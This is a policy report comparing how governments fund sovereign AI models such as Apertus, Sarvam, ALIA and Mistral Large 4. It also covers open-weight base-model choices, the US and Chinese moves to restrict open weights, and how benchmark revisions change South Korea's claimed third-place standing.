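In April 2025, India's government chose Sarvam AI, a private start-up backed by venture capital, to build a national model under the IndiaAI Mission. Private data-centre companies supply the mission's GPUs at agreed rates, and the government pays part of the bill. The mission allotted Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six months. Running continuously, these would provide about 18 million GPU hours, three times what the main training run of Switzerland's largest Apertus model used.

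In May 2025, within weeks of its selection, Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model made by further training one of Mistral's. Critics mocked the model for attracting only a few hundred downloads in its first days. At an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the company presented two models it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It published their weights under Apache 2.0 the following month.

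Sarvam's larger model is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks. A small router sends each token to only a few of them, so about a tenth of the model's 105 billion parameters are used for any one token. This makes the model cheaper to train and run than its size suggests. Pratyush Kumar, one of the founders, compared it favourably with DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model more than six times as large. But R1 was a year old by then, so even by the company's own comparison, Sarvam's model was well behind the leaders.

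Japan began with smaller awards to more developers. Since February 2024, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has funded computing time for selected companies and universities under a scheme called GENIAC. The first round had ten winners. Each award lasts for a fixed period, and the developers keep their models. The scheme helps many teams learn to train models, but none of them gets enough chips for long enough to approach the frontier.

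In December 2025 the government prepared a much larger programme. It planned to spend about 1 trillion yen (over $6 billion) across five years on a new company, whose participants would include the technology group SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks. Like South Korea, Japan thus moved from spreading chips among several teams to concentrating them in one company. The company would build a model of about a trillion parameters. Mistral released a preview of a model of that size in October 2026, within the first year of Japan's five-year plan.

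### Apertus, a model from public universities

Switzerland has documented its model more fully than any of these governments. The Swiss AI Initiative, which makes Apertus, brings together three public institutions: ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The phone company Swisscom is a strategic partner, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's website, *Apertus*, but it does not own the model.

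The support came mostly as computing time. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* puts the founding contribution in December 2023 at more than 10 million GPU hours on Alps, the centre's supercomputer. ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* later announced 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per GPU hour, the founding allocation would have been worth roughly as much as that four-year grant. Because the state had already paid for the machine, the universities could begin without first asking parliament for a large new budget.

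Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule puts the training compute of such a model at six operations per parameter per token. About two of these go into making a prediction and four into working out how each weight should change. With N parameters and D tokens, the larger model needs

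C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Hernández-Cano and colleagues' more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴.

They used up to 4,096 GPUs, each of which processed 723 tokens a second at full scale, for a total of about 3 million tokens a second. At this speed, 15 trillion tokens take 59 days, or 5.8 million GPU hours, close to the 6 million that the main run used. The real run took several months. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that with everything already in working order, it would take about 90 days and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which the centre gets from hydropower.

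Much of the delay came from running a new kind of work on a scientific supercomputer. Apertus was the largest job Alps had run. Slow file storage held up the GPUs, a fault in an Nvidia driver caused unpredictable slowdowns, and a bug in the operating system crashed whole machines. Hardware failed every few hours, so the engineers saved a copy of the model every 250 training steps and had each job queue the next one. By the end, expanding from 32 GPUs to 4,096 gave 80 percent of the ideal speed-up. Other countries with public supercomputers can expect a similar learning period, although they can now copy the Swiss solutions.

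The Apertus team followed stricter data rules than most developers accept. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell automated collectors to stay away. The team applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to older collections of web pages, removing text that collectors had been allowed to take at the time. It also filtered out personal information and toxic content. The remaining text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of it was not in English.

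The team also changed the training objective to discourage the model from reciting its sources. A language model normally learns by predicting every next token in a passage. Under the Goldfish objective, the training program leaves some tokens out of the error calculation, so it never trains the model to predict the whole passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages repeated 128 times in training, without hurting the model's performance on other tasks.

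The team published the weights, the training code, the scripts that reconstruct the data and many intermediate versions of the model, so anyone with enough chips could check or repeat the work. This is much more than releasing the weights alone, and few commercial developers could do the same without exposing their data to competitors and copyright lawyers.

### How well Apertus works, and who uses it

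Hernández-Cano and colleagues found in their own tests that Apertus was the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual benchmarks. But many early users were disappointed. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, recalls complaints within weeks of launch that it was "unusable" and failed at basic questions. The 70-billion-parameter model was well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

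The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. They had trained the larger of the existing models on 2 trillion more tokens and the smaller on 4 trillion more, according to the documentation page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*. The new version accepts images and sound, can reason at length before it answers, and handles 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. It cannot yet combine long reasoning with the use of external software tools, which seriously limits its ability to carry out tasks on its own.

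Apertus 1.5 is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, but users must also accept a usage policy and give their contact details before downloading the weights. The Swiss AI Initiative advises them to switch to new weights every six months so that requests to delete personal data take effect. A public office can legally keep using an old version indefinitely, but it can follow this advice only if somebody keeps funding new versions.

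Apertus has passed four million downloads, though downloads are a weak measure of use. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative models. One of the derivatives is a version of Singapore's SEA-LION. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore said his team chose Apertus because researchers can see exactly what went into it. He also accepted that full openness reduces performance, since it rules out some data.

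The Zurich software agency Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* explains that the main service uses GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, while a separate open-source edition uses Apertus. Liip found that version 1.5 followed instructions better and was more likely to indicate when it lacked information, but it still too often gave answers that its sources did not support. By September Liip had not used it in any client project. The agency blames some errors on the search software around the model, which once supplied an outdated figure for Zurich's population.

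Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies." That is a fair answer to people who expected a Swiss ChatGPT, but it does not help Liip, which needs a model that answers reliably and can get one cheaply from OpenAI. Apertus seems to succeed where openness or confidentiality is worth some loss of quality, as in translating Ticino's migration files.

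Training of Apertus 2.0 has begun, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. The team expects to release the model in 2027, with better programming, mathematics and agent skills, and describes it as the largest the team can train on its own machines. The team also hopes to collect everyday conversations for training, which chatbot companies have and universities lack. Since September 2026, users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, have been able to choose Apertus and agree to share their chats anonymously with the researchers.

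The capacity of the Alps supercomputer limits Apertus. At its peak, the project used 38 percent of the machine's GPUs, which other scientists also need. Lavrovsky concedes that people disagree about how the country should allocate them. A larger model would sharpen that disagreement, and a public consortium can't resolve it by raising money from investors.

### Consortia with more members and less computing

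Spain's ALIA project resembles Apertus in most respects. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center leads it and trained a 40-billion-parameter model from scratch on its own machine, MareNostrum 5. The model covers 35 European languages, with special attention to Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician, and has an Apache 2.0 licence. Spanish hardware often has several public owners and funders. For example, CNAS lists a $97.1 million project in Galicia for AI in health, with contributions from the national government, the regional government and the European supercomputing programme.

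OpenEuroLLM spreads the work further, across 20 European universities, companies and computing centres. It began in February 2025 and is coordinated by Charles University in Prague. Its budget is €37.4 million over three years, of which the European Union pays a little over half. Its teams apply for time on European public supercomputers and aim to cover all the official EU languages with fully open models. The budget is larger than Switzerland's cash grant, but it has to support 20 institutions, and the consortium lacks the effective control of a supercomputer that the Swiss team has.

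Latam-GPT shows that a public model can start with little money. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence leads the project, with contributors across Latin America, on a reported budget of about $550,000. By comparison, the main run of Apertus alone would have cost $15 million at the assumed rent of $2.50 per GPU hour. The Latin American team instead built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and concentrated on collecting regional material, which foreign developers have less reason to do well. It presented the model in February 2026, a month before Chile's president Gabriel Boric, who had promoted it, left office. A project this small would be easy for a new government to neglect, although its partners in other countries give it some protection.

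### Mistral and the British fund

France has no public developer comparable in size to Mistral, which was founded in 2023 and belongs mostly to its founders and private investors. The state investment bank Bpifrance has also invested in the company. In January 2026, shortly after the Franco-German partnership on public administration, the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement for Mistral's products. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) says that President Emmanuel Macron has made the company the standard-bearer of French innovation.

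Mistral pays for its chips with private capital. Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026) reports that the company raised €3 billion in September 2026, in a round that valued it at more than €21 billion. On 6 October it opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters that can read text and images. Mistral trained the model for two months in its own European data centres. The operation is large by the standards of state-backed developers, but OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in the year.

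According to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the model is a mixture of experts with 52 billion parameters active per token, and Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips. If all the chips ran for the full two months, they supplied about 5.5 million chip hours, slightly less than the main run of Apertus. Mistral's chips were probably faster, and it trained the model a year later with newer methods. Even so, the comparison suggests that the size of its computer was not the Swiss team's main weakness. Mistral's freedom to use other data, larger staff and spending on post-training may explain more of the difference.

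Mistral alone decides how open its models are. It kept its first Large model closed in early 2024, published the second under a licence that barred commercial use, and released Large 4's immediate predecessor under Apache 2.0. It launched Large 4 as an open-weight model "built for AI sovereignty", but three days later its documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as coming soon. Mistral had promised the weights for 27 October and wanted to examine the model with developers, security specialists and public authorities first. Waiting was a sensible precaution for a model it advertises for cyber defence, but it meant that governments could not yet run the model on their own machines, which was the main attraction of the offer.

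In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) reported on 29 October that Mistral claimed first place among open models for programming agents and cyber defence, and was pitching Large 4 to businesses that feared losing access to closed AI. In its announcement, Mistral had called the first benchmark results preliminary and admitted that the model needed to improve in several areas.

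Mistral gives France a developer that can raise billions without adding to the public debt, but the state has limited power over it. A future government could buy less from Mistral, and the company's investors could prefer customers elsewhere. Macron cannot stand in the 2027 presidential election, so it will soon be clearer how much of Mistral's support depended on him. Its move into data centres and its private customers should make it less vulnerable than a project that depends on one ministry's grant.

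Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which the government started in April 2026 with £500 million, makes smaller investments in more companies, typically £1 million to £10 million in return for shares. It can also provide up to a million GPU hours on public supercomputers, fast visas and help selling to government. A separate programme offers £282 million in grants for shared resources such as datasets and automated laboratories.

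These amounts are too small to train a large national model. A million GPU hours is a sixth of what the main run of Apertus used, and the whole fund is worth less than a fifth of Mistral's latest round. The fund does not appear to be aiming for such a model. By July it had backed four companies, which work on computing infrastructure, machines that learn from their own experience, drug design and new materials. One of them, Isomorphic Labs, began as a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so buying a stake in a London company does not necessarily bring it under British control.

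Some venture capitalists called the fund a "drop in the ocean" next to global investment, and said that expensive electricity and slow grid connections were the larger obstacles. Representatives of the creative industries feared that public money would reach companies that train on copyrighted work without permission. John Healey still added £140 million to the fund in his first budget as chancellor, mainly for buying from British AI companies and investing in robotics.

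### What each arrangement makes easy or hard

The Swiss initiative made its first release 21 months after its founding, while Sarvam presented its 105-billion-parameter model ten months after being selected. But the Swiss also had to adapt a new supercomputer for the work, and Sarvam had already trained smaller models. Money and existing skill probably affect speed at least as much as the developer's legal form.

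Openness is more closely tied to who owns the model. The universities behind Apertus benefit when others study their work, so they published far more than the weights. Mistral and Humain have products to sell, and each can reconsider what it gives away with every new model. A government that wants lasting openness should therefore make it a condition of supplying money or chips, as South Korea did for its contest.

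Continuity is the hardest quality to judge because most of these projects are too new to have been through a change of government. The entries in the last column of the table are therefore more expectations than findings.

| Arrangement | Speed | Scale | Openness | Continuity after a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State institute or state-owned company (TII, MBZUAI, Humain) | Fast once the rulers agree | Easy to fund, though TII chose smaller models | At the owner's discretion | Rarely tested in the Gulf; rulers can reorganise a project at any time |
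| Subsidised chips for private developers (India, Japan's GENIAC) | Fast for a team with data and staff ready | Hard when many teams share the chips | Depends on the terms of the subsidy | The company can outlive the scheme but may not afford its next model |
| Public research consortium (Apertus, ALIA, OpenEuroLLM, Latam-GPT) | Slower, especially with many members | Hard to exceed the public supercomputer | Easiest, including data and code | Good while multi-year grants last; published work remains usable |
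| Private company favoured by the state (Mistral) | Fast | Easiest outside the Gulf, if investors stay willing | Can change with each model | Good if private customers replace public ones |
| State venture fund (Britain) | Fast for small investments | Too small for a large general model | Left mostly to each company | Shares remain public property, but new investment needs new budgets |

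## Open weights as a way into model development

Few newcomers can spend as much as Switzerland or Mistral did before having anything to show. Published weights let them start with a model that already works. Latam-GPT's team started from Llama and Sarvam from a Mistral model, while Naver reused only an encoder. A newcomer's costs and its control over the final model depend on how much of the training it then does itself.

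### Three routes and their costs

Fine-tuning is the cheapest. A developer takes a finished model and trains it on a limited set of examples, such as questions about local law with good answers. Many developers save memory with low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original table of weights W and trains only a small correction:

W′ = W + B × A

A table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million weights. If B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, the correction holds only 262,144 weights, or 0.4 percent as many. Fine-tuning works well for changing a model's tone, format or specialty, but poorly for teaching it a language that the base model has barely seen.

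Developers can adapt an open-weight model to a local language through continued pretraining. They keep training it to predict the next token, using local newspapers, books and public records. They usually mix in some text like the original training data, because a model trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned earlier. They may also extend the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments. A tokenizer designed mainly for English can split one Greek or Burmese word into many pieces, which makes answers slower and leaves less room for long documents. The makers of Greece's Krikri and of the Llama-based versions of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM used this approach.

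A developer that trains from scratch chooses the data, tokenizer and design itself. Because the computing needed rises in proportion to the amount of text, the main training run of Apertus gives a yardstick for all three routes:

| Route for a 70-billion-parameter model | Training text | GPU hours | Rent at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 million tokens | 40 | $100 |
| Continued pretraining | 100 billion tokens | 40,000 | $100,000 |
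| Training from scratch | 15 trillion tokens | 6 million | $15 million |

The last row is the Apertus run, and the other two rows scale that run down to illustrative amounts of text. The figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can easily cost more than the chips on the cheaper routes. Even so, the differences between the rows explain why most governments don't attempt a run like Apertus.

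### What control a newcomer gets

All three routes allow a government to run the model on its own machines. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic. According to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, the United States had controlled the chips that train AI models but never a model. The department reversed its decision, but foreign customers had seen that the US government could cut them off. The day after the controls, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Lawfare treats both releases as responses to the American decision, which plausibly explains their timing and marketing. But nobody prepares a model in two days, so the demand for an alternative must have existed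 already.

Running a model locally also keeps its records on the user's own servers. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that in January 2026 an American judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. A ministry with its own copy of a model also decides when to replace it. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* explains that an update by an outside provider can force an office to repeat tests it may have run on hundreds of its own cases.

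This control requires hardware. New laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, according to the Atlantic Council. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 22 such laptops. A country without a suitable data centre may therefore have to rent foreign machines to run the strongest open models, even if it has its own copies.

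Open weights allow only limited inspection of a model. Engineers who have them can test the model without its maker's knowledge and examine its internal calculations. But they usually can't see the training data, so they don't know what the maker left out or whether it trained the model to behave differently in some rare situation. Fine-tuning or continued pretraining doesn't tell them, and it leaves most of the original developer's design decisions in place. Only a developer that trains a model from scratch can know how it was trained and make all the design decisions itself.

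A newcomer that fine-tunes Llama or Qwen depends on Meta or Alibaba to publish a successor and to license it on terms the newcomer can use. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, grants no rights to companies based in the European Union, so a European project that built on an earlier Llama could not simply move to Llama 4. In September 2026, another Lawfare article compared Chinese open weights with the subsidised telecom equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to Ethiopia, which took years to regain bargaining power over its network. The comparison is strongest where a government also buys chips, cloud service and support from one supplier. The weights alone are much easier to replace than a telephone network, because a developer can usually rerun its fine-tuning on another base model.

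### Why newcomers publish their results

A newcomer that has fine-tuned a public model has little to protect, since any rival can download the same base. Publishing the weights can win over local companies and offices that would hesitate to depend on a small supplier, and it lets outside researchers find faults at no cost to the developer. Sometimes the funder requires publication, as South Korea's ministry did in its contest.

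*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* covers 50 projects in data to January 2026. Of these, 26 had permissive licences and 11 published weights with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use. Another six had promised weights but not yet released them. Only three were clearly closed: Brazil's SoberanIA at its launch, an Omani model for internal government use and a Vietnamese administrative pilot. A developer that trains a model from scratch and publishes its weights also gives later newcomers a base that is neither American nor Chinese. AI Singapore's use of Apertus is an early example.

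### Which base models they choose

Meta's Llama family is the most common starting point, appearing in 14 of the 25 projects that disclose a base model in CNAS's June 2026 data. Models from Mistral, Google and Alibaba follow. But in 2025 newer projects were turning to Alibaba's Qwen. Chavez found that only one national project, Singapore's SEA-LION, had used Qwen before that year, and that one new project adopted it in each quarter of 2025. Two of those four were in Thailand, one was in Uganda, and the other was the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think. Thailand and the Emirates are close American partners, and K2 Think came out only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a huge data-centre project with American companies.

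Both counts can be right because CNAS's figure is a running total and Chavez's describes recent additions. Llama gained most of its projects while it had few serious rivals. At four new projects a year, Qwen would need more than two years to get from five projects to Llama's 14, even if Llama gained no more.

The units also differ. Several projects use more than one base model, so Chavez counted 36 uses across 23 projects. Llama had 14, which was 39 percent of the uses but 61 percent of the projects. Mistral had seven uses, Google's Gemma six and Qwen five. CNAS's later figure for Llama is still 14, although the number of projects that disclose a base has risen to 25. Unless CNAS reclassified older entries, none of the recently added projects uses Llama.

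The index probably understates changes of base model, because it dates a project by its launch. SEA-LION began in 2023, but AI Singapore didn't release a version built on Qwen until late 2025. Of the about 63 model projects CNAS tracks, 25 have a known base and 21 were trained from scratch, which leaves at least 17 that don't disclose a base. A government that depends on American goodwill has a reason not to disclose a Chinese base, so Qwen's share could be higher.

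Chavez estimated that Chinese models could account for about a quarter of new national projects by the end of 2027 if Qwen kept up its pace. He doubted that the supply of open models was secure. Meta had judged its new Muse Spark unsuitable for open release, and Alibaba had hinted at keeping more models closed. Mistral, the obvious European alternative, had not gained a new national project since Poland's PLLuM in February 2025, though Morocco has since agreed to develop models with it. In July 2026 Alibaba seemed to change course when it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

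### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Epoch AI's latest estimates put the best open model four months and about 8 points behind the best closed model on its capability index. These figures seem to disagree, since gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months at the frontier's average pace. The mismatch is probably due to progress coming in jumps. The lag in months measures how long ago a closed model first reached the score of today's best open one, so a big recent closed release can widen the gap in points while the lag in months stays short.

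Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts the performance gap between open and closed models at about 15 percent, which is hard to translate into time. Users still seem to value the difference. In *After Jensen Huang’s exit, what lies ahead for Nvidia’s open-source AI ambitions?*, Jose cites research that attributes about 80 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, to closed models. But OpenRouter's data excludes models that organisations run on their own machines, which is how a government concerned about sovereignty would want to run them.

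A newcomer would be at least as far behind the frontier as the open model it builds on, and spending six months adapting the best one would increase the lag to about ten months. A model that far behind may be adequate for translating documents, but much less so for defending a power grid against attackers who use the latest systems.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

China and the United States both moved towards restricting access to Chinese AI models in July 2026. Early that month, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within days the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026)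 expected the administration to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms. Yet on 23 July the two governments and the 19 other members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum endorsed open-source AI built with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

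The next day, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, replied by signing Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked the US government to avoid premature restrictions and instead fund computing and shared datasets. They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of using it to copy their work. The letter never mentions China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

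Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was more outspoken. He had told Axios that Chinese models were excellent and that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). He promoted the letter in his first post on X, writing that open models "enable sovereignty" (Fortune, 2026). Huang resigned on 12 November (Reuters, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*, 2026), and Jose asks whether his successors will support open models as strongly.

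OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first but joined later, and the list grew to nearly 150 companies. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* supports the letter but points out that signatories have their own interests, such as Nvidia, which sells more chips if many small developers build models everywhere. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a ban on open weights but wants chip controls, mandatory safety tests and action against distillation. The newspaper says these measures would favour companies that already own large amounts of computing power. Anthropic says its concern about authoritarian governments does not depend on open weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for China's army.

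### The draft Chinese controls

On 16 October China published the most concrete proposal so far. It would add 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some large models, to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri saw a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. That support won Chinese developers a worldwide following, especially after DeepSeek's release in January 2025.

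Reports differ on which models the draft covers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says a covered model must have been trained on "important data" (data whose leak could harm the state or society) and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* describes these as separate grounds and adds a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 15 times the training compute of Apertus. If the grounds are separate, size alone would bring Kimi K3 under the controls.

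Most national projects build on much smaller models. The parameter threshold is more than 60 times the size of the Qwen model behind K2 Think. The draft would cut off very few options for a newcomer that wants a modest language model, unless a small model entered the top ten. It would cut off more for a newcomer aiming near the frontier.

China's proposed export controls would not cover technology that is already public, and Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that open-source development would qualify for automatic licences. But a temporary rule that took effect with the draft already requires companies to register relevant exports in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that no earlier revision of the list included such a rule and suggests that Beijing wants to use the data to decide what to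 license. The consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. The effect on open weights will depend largely on whether licences remain automatic for unusually capable models.

### What a ban could reach

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty. The answers depend on which activity the government prohibits.

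A ban on publication binds only developers within a government's reach, so Beijing can stop Moonshot from publishing its weights but Washington can't. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) find no US legal tool for regulating weights once a developer has published them. A January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration soon abandoned, covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights.

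Washington could instead prohibit Americans from using Chinese models. It could enforce a ban fairly well against federal contractors, cloud providers and large websites that host weights, but would struggle against a company that had already downloaded a model, modified it and renamed it. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would limit what Americans can sell to the company, but wouldn't delete any copy of Kimi. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, because a developer needs them before it has any weights to publish.

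If the United States banned Chinese models domestically, a Thai developer could still download Qwen but might worry about losing American customers. A Chinese ban on publishing model weights would deprive that developer of its next base model. Restrictions on American open weights would hurt the many projects that use Llama.

### Security and sovereignty

The first argument for restricting open weights is that nobody can recall them after publication. A company that sells access to a closed model can block a suspicious account, fix a newly discovered weakness or switch the model off. It can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's computer. As The Wire China (2026) explains, weights cross borders through channels that governments often cannot monitor. The signatories of the Nvidia letter concede that developers lose control of weights they release and that versions modified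 by others are hard to trace.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and its low cost appeals to criminals as much as to small ministries. China's commerce ministry gives a similar reason for its draft, citing models that could write and alter malicious code to attack critical infrastructure. If open models follow closed ones by four months, defenders have about that long to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, and less if attackers can use it more easily than defenders can. This supports testing a model before release, when a government can still prevent publication.

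The case against restricting open weights is that countries lose control over their access to AI when all capable models are behind someone else's account system. Hindustan Times argues that open weights prevent one government from switching off another's national capability overnight. The controls on Fable 5 make that risk hard to dismiss as hypothetical. The letter's signatories add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) disputes that open systems are inherently less secure and warns that American restrictions would hand leadership in open models to other countries. A ban in one country may also do little for safety if developers in another soon publish an equivalent model.

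The weakest part of the letter is its comparison of open weights with open-source software. When a volunteer finds a flaw in a program, its users can install the repair, but an attacker has no reason to install a safer version of a model. Still, the security argument for restricting open weights is weak for most of the models that national projects build or adapt, because they are far less capable than the systems that worry governments. Restricting them would greatly hinder newcomers but barely affect attackers, who can already use better public models.

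*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each model after assessing its risks. Cheung and Wang see China moving towards a similar system, with free release of basic models, security reviews for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive. Tests for dangerous abilities are still unreliable, so developers may release some models too openly or restrict others unnecessarily. If the US and Chinese governments set the rules alone, the countries that depend most on open weights will have no say. South Korea may soon have to decide how openly to release its own planned frontier model, because its government calls the model a strategic asset and may hesitate to let everyone download it.

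## What a claim to third place measures

In August 2026 South Korea's government gained outside support for the idea that the country had joined the top three AI powers. According to Kim (2026), in *AAII*, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, announced that South Korea held "a clear third place" behind the United States and China. The company mainly compared scores on its own Intelligence Index. Some other measures put South Korea as high as first, while others put it behind the Gulf states.

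The index is a weighted average of test results. In version 5.0.1, current in late November, Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Several of the tests resemble work assignments more than exams. In one, the model gets the files of a simulated business project, such as spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts, and has up to 500 steps to produce the required documents.

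Most of the index's tests are in English, and Artificial Analysis scores performance in 16 languages, including Korean, separately. This matters for models built to serve a country's own language. In the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom reports scores of 80.2 for its A.X K1 and 76.5 for China's DeepSeek-V3.1 on KMMLU, a Korean knowledge test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in English, A.X K1 scored 8.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 13.0. The index includes a version of Humanity's Last Exam but not KMMLU. A.X K1 did not lead on every Korean test, however, and trailed DeepSeek-V3.1 by 11 points on KoBALT.

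Motif 3 was the best Korean model in August, with 47 points. 이 reports that the ministry presented this score as third place among countries and sixth among open-weight models. Ha Jung-woo, formerly the president's senior secretary for AI, said that South Korea came second in open-weight models, ahead of the United States. SemiAnalysis also found Motif 3 comfortably ahead of Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, the two best American open models. But a ranking of open models leaves out the strongest American systems, because their developers keep them closed.

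Artificial Analysis based its praise on more than Motif. Money Today (2026) reports four Korean developers with scores of at least 30, and Artificial Analysis also noted that KT and Trillion Labs were building their own model families. "Third" can therefore mean having the third-best model or the third-strongest group of developers.

### Whether the gap to the leader narrowed

The ministry also said that Korean models were closing in on the leader. In January the best Korean model scored 32 points and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 51. In August Motif 3 scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63. The gap had fallen from 19 points to 16, and the best Korean score had risen from 63 to 75 percent of the leader's. To meet the contest's target of 95 percent, a model would have needed 60 points in August.

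This improvement depends on counting Motif, which the ministry had just eliminated. Edaily reports 37 points for Upstage's contest model, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's. The best model from a team still in the contest was therefore 26 points behind Claude Opus 5, a wider gap than in January. Upstage's Solar Pro 4, a separate model, scored 42 later that month, still 21 points behind.

The January and August scores also come from different versions of the index. GPT-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.0, which had reset the scale. VentureBeat reports that top models scored about 50 on that version, down from 73 on the one before. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, in which three tests of practical tasks made up half the total. The August scores are from version 4.1.1, a smaller update that moved most models by less than a point, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).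 But one model gained 2.7 points, almost as much as the ministry said the gap had narrowed.

Each gap is a fair comparison at its own date, but the change from 19 to 16 reflects both progress in the models and changes in the tests. Separating the two would require the January models' scores on version 4.1.1.

Changing the tests can change a model's score substantially. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its index, which dropped a science test that leading models had mastered, added harder office work and gave more weight to questions that developers can't see in advance. Version 4.3 followed three days later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 51 instead of 63, although the model had not changed.

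Two Chinese models lost even more. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, gives their scores in August, before the revisions:

| Model | August, version 4.1.1 | After the September revisions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 34 | −36% |

If Motif 3 lost the same share of its score as DeepSeek's model, it would have about 32 points on version 4.3. That would put it 19 points behind Claude Opus 5, at 63 percent of Opus 5's score, which is the same gap and percentage as in January. Motif 3's real result could be better or worse, but a change of tests could plausibly cancel all of the announced progress.

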